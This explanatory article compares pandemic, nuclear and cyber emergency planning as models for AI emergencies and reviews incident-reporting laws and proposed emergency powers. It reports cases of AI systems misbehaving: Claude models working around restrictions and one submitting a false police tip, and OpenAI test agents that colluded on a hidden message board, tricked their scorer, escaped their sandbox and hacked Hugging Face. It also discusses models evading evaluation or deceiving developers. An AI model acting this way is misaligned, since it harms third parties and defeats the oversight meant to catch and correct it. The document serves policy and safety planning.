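# Pandemic and nuclear preparedness as models for AI emergency planning

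## The three models and what planners take from them

An AI emergency plan is a government's advance arrangements for detecting, declaring, containing and recovering from a severe AI incident. Planners worry about incidents such as the theft of a powerful model by a foreign state, an AI-assisted biological attack, and loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Little has been written about such plans. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that researchers on loss of control still concentrate almost exclusively on prevention and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some governments have listed AI as a hazard, including China, whose National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 places AI security incidents beside earthquakes,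 cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

A government that has never faced a severe AI emergency still has to plan for one, and it must decide what to copy from other fields. The main candidates are pandemic preparedness, the nuclear power industry's arrangements for accidents, and the computer emergency response teams (CERTs) that coordinate responses to cyber incidents. All three have decades of practice behind them, but each relies on some fact about its own hazard that planners can easily forget when they copy its procedures.

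### Pandemic preparedness

Pandemic preparedness begins with surveillance. Clinics, laboratories and health agencies constantly watch for unusual illness, because a small outbreak is much easier to stop than a large one. The International Health Regulations (IHR) bind 196 countries, according to PAHO, the Americas office of the World Health Organization (WHO). Each country must be able to detect an acute health event, assess it against shared criteria and, if it might become an international emergency, report it to WHO through a designated national office. In return, WHO runs a global early-warning service that gathers and shares what countries find.

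Stockpiles cover the period before factories can catch up. The US health department's *Center for the Strategic National Stockpile* describes a reserve of medicines, vaccines and supplies, many of them unavailable anywhere else. A standing office is meant to make the other parts work together. Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in 2022, and the Biden White House assigned it to advise the President, coordinate the agencies and build federal expertise.

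Nearly all pandemic preparedness depends on being able to identify the hazard biologically. A laboratory can isolate a pathogen and read its genome. A test that works in one city will work in the next, so doctors can tell whether patients on different continents have the same disease. Planners can stockpile a vaccine for years only because they know roughly which pathogen it will have to protect against.

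### Nuclear incident response

Nuclear planners know beforehand where an accident would happen. In the United States, a commercial reactor needs an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which must first have "reasonable assurance" that measures to protect the public can and will work. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Power Plants* traces much of the present system to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which exposed poor planning and communication among federal, state and local governments.

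The system sorts emergencies into four classes based on conditions inside the plant: notification of unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Plant staff recommend protective measures, and state or local officials decide on them. Two planning zones are set in advance. One reaches about 10 miles from the reactor, for radioactive material in the air, and the other about 50 miles, for contaminated food and water. In a general emergency, officials would normally evacuate at least a two-mile radius, plus the area up to five miles downwind. Each operator must rehearse its plan with the off-site authorities at least every two years, while the NRC inspects and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates. The NRC can shut down a reactor if its emergency preparedness falls short.

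The NRC also runs a resident inspector programme, launched in 1978, which now stations at least two inspectors at every plant. They visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks, watch repairs, hear safety complaints from employees and give the agency its first evaluation of any incident. To keep them independent, the agency limits each posting to seven years and discourages inspectors from socialising with plant staff. Federal rules require licensees to give NRC personnel unfettered access.

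Nuclear emergency planning assumes a known site and understood physics. After September 2001, the NRC reviewed whether terrorism had upset its planning and concluded that it had not, because the consequences would be the same whether an attack or a fault caused them. A regulator can reason that way only if it knows what a damaged reactor core can do. The NRC also has a long record to draw on, which no AI regulator has. In March 2026, it adopted changes that, with other measures, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, citing 25 years of data on which inspections find little. But the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* confirms that each plant keeps its two resident inspectors.

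### The CERT model

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-replicating program, spread across the early internet and infected about 6,000 computers. No organisation was responsible for dealing with it. William Scherlis of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the researcher Stephen Squires spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the teams at Berkeley and MIT that were trying to identify and stop the worm. Both men agreed that they never wanted to do it again, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). Scherlis wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". About six weeks after the worm, DARPA (1988) announced the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), with a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

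DARPA reasoned that the internet contained too many kinds of system for any single organisation to keep all the necessary experts on staff, so the centre would call on outside experts instead. By 1990 it had more than 600 contacts in industry, government and research. *CERT* (1990), an account by the centre's host, the Software Engineering Institute, describes the routine. A site reported an incident to a 24-hour contact point, the centre worked out with outside experts how serious it was, and it then told everyone else at risk what the problem was and what to do about it. The arrangement was informal and relied on trust, and sites reported incidents because they expected help. DARPA itself drew the comparison with biological viruses, so borrowing between these fields is older than the AI debate.

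This approach depends on the flaw being one that somebody can patch. Most of the incidents in those first years were caused by weak passwords or by sites not applying known fixes, so the remedy already existed and the team's task was to get people to use it. A coordinator with no remedy to pass on cannot end the incident, though it can still spread useful warnings.

### Borrowing for AI

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early attempt to combine these fields. It examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats to national security. Using a modified scenario analysis, the researchers name a threat, write a story around it, list ways officials might detect, prevent or respond to it, and then look for gaps. They require each scenario to be plausible but don't estimate its probability.

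In the first scenario, a company's new model speeds up the company's AI research tenfold, compared with two to three times for the previous generation. Competitors are close behind, so the company lets the model automate much of the research, and soon the staff can no longer check the model's work. The authors argue that the best time to intervene is before the acceleration takes off. They say the government should halt development, secure the model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model) and bring AI and national-security experts together within 48 hours of the first warning signs. In the second scenario, a foreign power steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, while the developer is pausing to build safeguards. In the third, a developer publishes the weights of a model it believes is safe, and within months someone finds a cheap way to bypass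 the safeguards and can use the model to develop biological weapons.

Wasil and colleagues offer almost no response to the theft or the public release. Nobody can recall copied weights, so they turn to prevention. They acknowledge that this seriously limits the exercise, since in two of the three cases the emergency plan is a security policy that applies before the emergency.

They found gaps in detection, escalation (passing an incident to a higher authority with more powers) and response. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report the results of safety tests, but not dangerous capabilities they noticed outside formal tests. A junior official who heard of such a capability might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why an AI system that is good at AI research is a security problem. Even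 if the right people were informed and had time to act, they had little planning to draw on.

Ten recommendations follow from this, and the table traces each to a field. "Named" means the paper cites the source; "inferred" means the recommendation resembles one of the three models, but the paper does not point this out.

| Recommendation | Where it comes from | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Regular interviews with employees of frontier developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose models | Nuclear security and aviation | Named |
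| Hotlines with staff who can recognise an AI emergency | Existing US tip lines for cyber incidents, suspicious activity and internet crime; the CERT contact point | Tip lines named, CERT inferred |
| Auditors or inspectors inside the companies | Nuclear resident inspectors | Named |
| An AI emergency preparedness office | The pandemic office, OPPR | Named |
| More expertise and threat awareness in government | CERT's work on user awareness | Inferred, and loosely |
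| Preparedness plans with triggers, conditions fixed in advance that oblige someone to act | A Department of Transportation emergency guidebook; nuclear emergency classes | Guidebook named, classes inferred |
| Regular drills | Nuclear off-site exercises | Inferred |
| Protection of model weights | Cybersecurity, physical security and insider-threat programmes | Practices named, but no emergency model behind them |
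| Clearer division of duties among agencies | The agreement between the NRC and FEMA's parent department on radiological emergencies | Named |
| International coordination | Cold War scientific dialogue; IHR alerts | Dialogue named, IHR inferred |

Nuclear power supplies more of the list than either of the other fields. This is a slight problem because inspectors and interviews suit a hazard that stays inside a known company's building. They would work well in the first scenario until control is lost, but would help very little once a foreign power has the weights.

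Wasil had made the case for the pandemic model alone a month earlier, in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*. It argued that Biden's order told agencies to test AI models for dangerous capabilities but left open what the government should do when a test came back positive. Wasil recommended copying five features of OPPR: a remit covering threats that no other agency handles, a duty to clarify who does what, advice on international cooperation, drills, and a direct line to the President. The list leaves out tests and vaccines, the parts of pandemic preparedness that stop a disease. All five features are administrative, so they could carry over even if the comparison between AI and disease is poor. Wasil concedes that scientists understand biological agents far better than they understand frontier AI systems, that much of the most worrying AI does not exist yet,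 and that AI threats are more varied than biological ones.

A year later, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US policy research organisation, examined loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to it or which warning signs to trust, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relies mostly on developers' own testing and monitoring, with limited outside checks, and a model may behave differently in testing than in use. Their advice overlaps with the 2024 list: shared criteria for detection, protected channels for whistleblowers, escalation protocols that developers rehearse, and stronger security for model weights. They go further on containment, which means stopping an incident from spreading or continuing before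 its cause is removed. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if the system has already gained significant control over resources. They call for research into containment methods because, in their account, fixes for loss of control have yet to be invented, whereas the first CERT could mostly distribute fixes that already existed.

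### What governments had adopted by late 2026

Several of the ten recommendations had some counterpart in practice by December 2026, usually a weaker one. The nearest thing to embedded inspectors is a promise by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to hire external auditors by 31 December, reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The promise is part of an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described as voluntary. An auditor hired by a company under a voluntary promise, however skilled, has a much weaker position than a resident inspector, who works for the government and has a legal right to enter.

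The White House also has an AI task force, which formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its officials have since met the six companies and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The task force could grow into the office that Wasil and colleagues wanted, and could settle which agency does what. But setting that deadline is different from the work they proposed, which was to forecast dangerous capabilities, write the plans and alert the President in an emergency.

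OPPR, the office they used as a model, has almost disappeared. It had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, and all of them had left by the end of June 2025, although Think Global Health notes that the law requires the administration to maintain the office. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that a single health official took it over in July 2026. Its outbreak playbook went to the National Security Council, and former officials could not say whether anyone there was following it. OPPR's decline suggests that creating a coordinating office by statute is easier than keeping it staffed, and that an AI version could be just as empty when it is needed. It does not count against having such an office.

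The Future Society, a nonprofit, observes that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Some organizations outside government have begun running drills. RAND runs exercises that simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's senior members during an AI crisis, and AI companies are reportedly running their own disaster drills, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. These exercises can show officials which decisions they would face, but they can't test a federal plan because nobody has written one. Chatham House suggests that a United Nations office could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents. It is unclear how far federal agencies have gone with the interviews, the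 hotlines, the awareness work and the protection of model weights.

Critics doubt that borrowed plans would work even if governments adopted them in full. An AI incident may be over before officials can meet. Its first signs may look like an ordinary outage or hack, so that nobody can tell whether an emergency has begun. And it may differ so much from earlier disasters that plans based on them prepare governments for the wrong event.

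## Deciding when an AI incident is an emergency

An emergency plan takes effect only when someone decides that an emergency has begun. The first person to notice an incident usually has little evidence and good reasons to wait, whether the incident is a strange fever, a falling coolant level or an AI agent on a website it should not be using. Public health, nuclear power and finance deal with this by setting rules in advance for who must report what, and how fast.

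### Alarm rules in the older fields

Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify WHO immediately of even a single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, whatever the context, according to WHO's *IHR Brief 2*. For other events, national officials use a decision chart to judge whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. The country must notify WHO if the event meets at least two of these four criteria. The chart, in a copy published by Bahrain's Ministry of Health, also covers events "of unknown causes or sources", so a cluster of unexplained deaths can qualify before a laboratory has identified the cause. Countries should be able to assess an urgent event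 within 48 hours, and they must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, according to the text of Article 6 given by the Council of the EU. WHO later makes a separate decision, with outside advice, on whether the event is an international emergency.

US nuclear plants assign incidents to one of four emergency classes using "emergency action levels", which are instrument readings and observable events that the operator defines in advance with the regulator's approval. Once a reading passes one of these levels, NRC regulations give plant staff 15 minutes to declare the matching emergency, and they don't have to show that radiation has hurt anyone. Staff then have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities, and must notify the NRC within an hour of the declaration.

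Financial regulation adds a rule for repeated small failures. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks, insurers and similar firms report major technology failures. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) summarises its thresholds, which include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, two or more member states affected, and a cost above €100,000. If the same root cause produces at least two incidents within six months, and together they pass the thresholds, firms must report them as one major incident, even if each was too small to report alone.

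### What AI developers must report

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
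- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident where a model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

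New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act is not yet in force, although the state had opened registration for large developers by November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

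In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance, adds firm deadlines. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that reporting an incident under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing.

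| Rule | What sets it off | Deadline | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHR | One case of a listed disease, or two of four risk questions answered yes | Immediate for listed diseases; otherwise 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify | In force |
| US nuclear plants | A preset reading or event at the plant | 15 minutes to declare, 15 more to notify state and local authorities | In force |
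| DORA | Thresholds for clients, duration, countries and cost | 4 hours after classification, at most 24 after awareness | In force |
| SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours after a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
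| EU AI Act (most capable general-purpose models) | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Same as the AI Act | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, longer for other harms | Voluntary |

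The middle column probably matters more than the gap between 15 minutes and 15 days. A nuclear operator reports a condition that could lead to harm, while an AI developer, with few exceptions, reports harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, for example, did not cover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). By late August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, was asking the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

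### A stress test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules of this kind would catch real incidents. They gathered 27 candidate criteria from AI law, incident databases and the older fields, and kept those that recurred across several frameworks and that an assessor could realistically apply. The result is a flowchart with eight steps:

1. AI causation: did an AI system help cause the incident?
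2. Scope: does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough without proof of harm, as with the IHR's listed diseases.
4. Pattern: do earlier incidents share the root cause? If so, the assessor treats them as one, as under DORA.
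5. Harm: what kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Spread: does containment need several countries to cooperate?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that threatens other systems?

The framework gives each incident one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, which is a higher bar than a national emergency. "Alert" means that governments should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. For each of ten incidents, the researchers worked out whether the framework would have flagged it, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome changed.

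The framework escalated five incidents. The clearest was an espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against critical infrastructure in several countries until Anthropic detected and disrupted it. The framework escalated this case immediately, and it worked reliably when, as here, an incident was severe in itself and AI's role was clear. Two Russian influence operations also escalated. One mass-produced fake news, and the other spread propaganda across the web for chatbots to pick up. The remaining two incidents were the mass creation of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok and psychological harm among chatbot users.

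Those last two incidents were much harder to classify. Each image or conversation did limited harm, and nobody can tell from a single case whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The incidents escalated only because the pattern step allowed the assessors to treat the individual cases as a group. Gomez and colleagues report that both incidents scored Level 3 in several categories of harm, but neither reached Level 4 in any. The framework has no rule for combining categories, so the assessors probably relied partly on their own judgement to pass the incidents through a step with a Level 4 threshold.

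Near misses were also difficult, because the harm had not happened yet. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, but an attacker could have used the tokens to do serious damage, so the near-miss step produced an alert. The other alert was for an incident in which an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Nobody has identified the agent's operator.

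The framework ruled out an alleged ricin plot in India because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and it ruled out the Israeli military's AI targeting systems because of its military exclusion. It also ruled out a case in which OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The framework covers AI only as a cause of incidents, and in this case the AI was a possible source of warning.

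The test covered only ten incidents, and the people who designed the criteria also chose the incidents and judged the results. It is therefore better evidence of where such rules fail than of how often they succeed.

### Four faults in the design

Gomez and colleagues trace the difficulties to four faults that they also find in current law. One is waiting for confirmed harm even though the danger comes earlier. For example, a developer may know that someone has copied its model weights but be unable to see what the thief does next. They would require a report before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

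They read SB 53 as requiring death, injury or property damage before a theft of model weights counts as an incident. That wording comes from the law's whistleblower section. The definition that governs company reports leaves out property damage, so the flaw is slightly worse than they describe. If a foreign state stole a frontier model, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California until the theft had led to an injury or catastrophic harm.

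The laws also assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but SB 53's "single incident" wording does not provide for counting them together. DORA's rule on shared root causes would be fairly easy to copy, at least within one company. Applying it across companies would require developers to share data, and even that would not always be enough. Investigators linked the Russian operations through intelligence work and journalism, and the AI systems' own records would not have revealed the pattern.

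A third weakness is thresholds that nobody can apply in practice. Before a developer can report an "infringement" of fundamental-rights obligations under the EU AI Act, it has to work out which obligations apply and what a breach would look like in its own data. SB 53 has clear numerical thresholds, but they are so high that a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall below them. DORA uses several moderate thresholds that firms can measure.

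Finally, the laws apply to discrete events, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Counting that figure as an incident would keep regulators on permanent alert, but excluding it would mean they are never alerted to these harms. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses pass a set tolerance. Developers would have to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set limits. Most of this looks like work for ordinary regulators, but an emergency plan needs the part that would detect a sudden jump in harm.

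### The false tip in Philadelphia

A small incident from July 2026 shows how much the response to an AI incident depends on who is monitoring. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

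Gomez and colleagues did not assess this incident, so the author applies their criteria here, and another assessor might decide some steps differently. AI causation is clear, since the model sent the tip, and no exclusion applies. Whether to escalate immediately depends on what "loss of developer control" means. If it means that regaining control would be very difficult or impossible, the incident does not qualify, because nothing suggests that Anthropic could not have stopped the model. If it means that a model did something its developer neither intended nor noticed, the incident qualifies. The stricter reading seems right, because under the looser one a spam message to a police website would call for international coordination.

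The pattern step applies because Anthropic found a series of such actions, and in most of them Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Grouping them changes little at the harm step because Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal, and there is no sign of spread across borders or of permanent damage. The incident still qualifies for an alert under the near-miss step. A model under test had given false information to a murder inquiry, and the same failure could recur with a more capable model and a more convincing tip.

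SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report this incident, even if Haiku 4.5 is large enough to fall under the law. Nobody died or was injured, and the harm was far below the catastrophic threshold. The deception clause covers models that deceive their developer, but this one misled the police. The two-month delay would not have counted against Anthropic either, because the 15-day deadline runs from discovery. New York's 72-hour deadline also starts only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A nuclear plant can meet its 15-minute limit because staff monitor the instruments constantly, and neither state law sets a comparable standard for monitoring AI agents.

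### When the signs are ambiguous

The tip was at least easy to recognise once someone found it. Sceptics of borrowing alarms from other fields expect that more serious incidents may not be. An AI model, unlike a virus, might behave differently because it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* includes among its indicators models that change their behaviour to evade evaluation and models that hide their reasoning from inspection tools. A clean test result is therefore less informative about a model than a negative laboratory test is about a patient. The same problem limits SB 53's deception clause, the only one of its four that requires no actual harm. The clause can apply only if the developer catches the deception, so more skilful deception is less likely to be reported.

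Developers also hold most of the evidence. Gomez and colleagues point out that they are often the only ones who can see a danger early, and that they have the least incentive to report it. Governments have similarly concealed disease outbreaks. After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, the revised IHR allowed WHO to use unofficial reports and to ask the government concerned to verify them. SB 53 partly follows this approach by letting the public report incidents and by protecting safety staff who warn the authorities. But the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public, and New York's act makes the same distinction.

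The lack of agreed warning signs that Somani and colleagues found in 2025 is harder to fix. Experts disagreed over COVID-19 too, but they agreed on which virus they were discussing. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed five warning levels for loss of control. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled evaluations, while Level 2 includes isolated incidents in production, meaning real use. The Philadelphia tip would be hard to place because it came from Anthropic's own testing and internal use but reached a real police site. This is where the objection from Gomez and colleagues is strongest. They argue that better thresholds alone will not help much, because triggers depend on definitions, and definitions depend on data.

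An alarm does not require certainty. The IHR's listed diseases, the nuclear action levels and the immediate-escalation step all apply before anyone has proved harm. The IHR also covers events of unknown cause. Gomez and colleagues, however, made AI causation a precondition, so their framework excluded the ricin plot. They argue that every framework they compared has a causation requirement, but that is hard to reconcile with the IHR's decision chart. An AI agency can't investigate every unexplained crime or outage, but it could keep a case open while someone checks whether AI was involved.

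Early alarms will often be false. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring finds 10,000 odd events a year, ten of them dangerous. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. If every alarm meant convening ministers or shutting down a widely used model, officials would soon stop responding. Developers might also search less hard for incidents, since under SB 53 the deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery.

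How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm sets in motion. The lowest nuclear class, a notification of unusual event, mainly alerts people, and a country that notifies WHO has not declared an international emergency. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's guidelines for generative AI services define four levels of severity, which would allow a similar gradation. A hundred false alarms a year are tolerable if each takes a duty officer only an afternoon, so an early trigger for AI makes sense if the first response is that small. Someone would still need the job of deciding which reports to escalate. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and may pass them to the Governor or the federal government, but the law does not make anyone responsible for declaring an AI emergency.

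## Acting in time: powers, response teams and automatic stops

Declaring an AI emergency is useful only if someone can then respond. Planners have borrowed an incident regime from nuclear power, biology and aviation, emergency powers from national security, response teams from cybersecurity, and automatic stops from reactors and stock exchanges. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which gave planners a real incident to test these designs on.

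### Reporting a broken promise

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, because the worst accident in any of them could kill thousands of people within months. Ortega proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable risk. For example, a developer might claim that the model cannot help someone without security training to find and exploit software flaws, and support the claim with a trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't.

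An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the developer finds that an attacker is using the model to get into an electricity substation, it has to report this even if the power supply isn't disrupted. Nuclear operators already work this way. In 2024, one notified the NRC because a plant's secondary containment, which limits the release of radioactive material in a meltdown, had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of an impending meltdown.

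The developer would have 24 hours from discovery to notify a government agency, the same limit that US laboratories have when an engineered organism escapes. The agency would coordinate containment, for instance by bringing grid companies and other agencies together to restore power. Afterwards it could examine the model, look for the root cause and order all relevant developers to improve their defences. Improving defences this way can be slow. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the NRC did not issue new fire rules until 1980.

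Ortega acknowledges that a developer could avoid reports by claiming less, and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims. The proposal does not specify how much evidence "weakens" a claim. It covers only models that the public can use, although Ortega notes that a similar case could cover models used inside a company.

### Powers over companies

An agency can coordinate containment only if companies have to obey it. According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in September 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. The Centre proposed emergency powers that would let the government demand information from AI companies, give them orders and, where needed, limit the use of a model. Companies would also have to report serious incidents,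 and the leading ones would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness. The Centre based the proposals on Britain's approach to biological security.

The Centre wrote its recommendations for an AI bill that ministers were then expected to publish. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reports that by December 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham was indicating that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill. There is therefore still no law to provide the proposed powers.

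The US government has shown that it can restrict AI models. In 2026, the Trump administration temporarily imposed restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep adversaries from using their technology, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An emergency might require a different power, such as ordering a company to halt an internal test. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI "kill switch" bill. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill would also create a post in the Department of Commerce to oversee AI security.

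Powers to compel information already exist, but they can work slowly. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in and similar incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state sued in November, alleging that the company had answered with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though "losing control" apparently has a looser meaning here than in emergency planning. A court may eventually decide what information OpenAI owed the state, but in an emergency officials would need it within hours.

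### Response teams and the luck of WannaCry

Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) need less legal authority because they rely on cooperation. The Software Engineering Institute, which hosted the first CERT, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share threat information among operators of critical infrastructure. These arrangements cover studying flaws and passing on warnings, but neither includes the power to make a company stop a model.

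The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how much a team can achieve without such power. WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Within a day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, according to Chatham House, which puts the cost at £92 million for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and around $8 billion worldwide. Private companies led the first response together with Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre, and Chatham House judges that their informal information sharing was agile and effective. But more than 34% of NHS trusts found files encrypted, and some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time.

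The defenders had a remedy to pass on because WannaCry exploited a known flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. By the evening, an independent researcher had also stopped the spread by buying a web address that the malware checked before running. If the malware got an answer from that address, it shut itself down. Emergency planners can't count on an attacker leaving an off switch in the code. If an AI model's weights are stolen, a response team also can't recall them or make the thief install a patch.

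### The speed objection

Incident regimes, emergency powers and response teams all depend on people having time to confer. Gruetzemacher describes cases in which they would not have time, such as groups of AI systems competing for electricity or money so quickly that they exhaust the supply before anyone can intervene.

The precedents Ortega cites for government containment are mostly slow by this standard. The Federal Aviation Administration closed US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. But the authorities took 36 hours to evacuate the town nearest Chernobyl, and Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation around Three Mile Island only after about 56 hours. Aviation officials were quick partly because they already controlled the airspace and could reach the pilots, whereas no government has comparable control over the world's running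 AI models.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and a released one, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a small part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR, which found that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

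Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The Record reported that Hugging Face approached law enforcement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of the White House briefing relies on one unnamed source.

| Date, 2026 | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices both around 26 May. | First signs |
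| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the test and find the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. | Missed chance |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over a shared software service. OpenAI takes it offline, fixes the flaws and resumes testing. | Partial containment |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board. | Start of the incident |
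| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. | Harm |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by an unknown party's AI agent and has told law enforcement. | Victim's notice |
| 19 July | Agents gain broad access to some of OpenAI's own systems, and a monitoring tool raises an alert. | Developer's detection |
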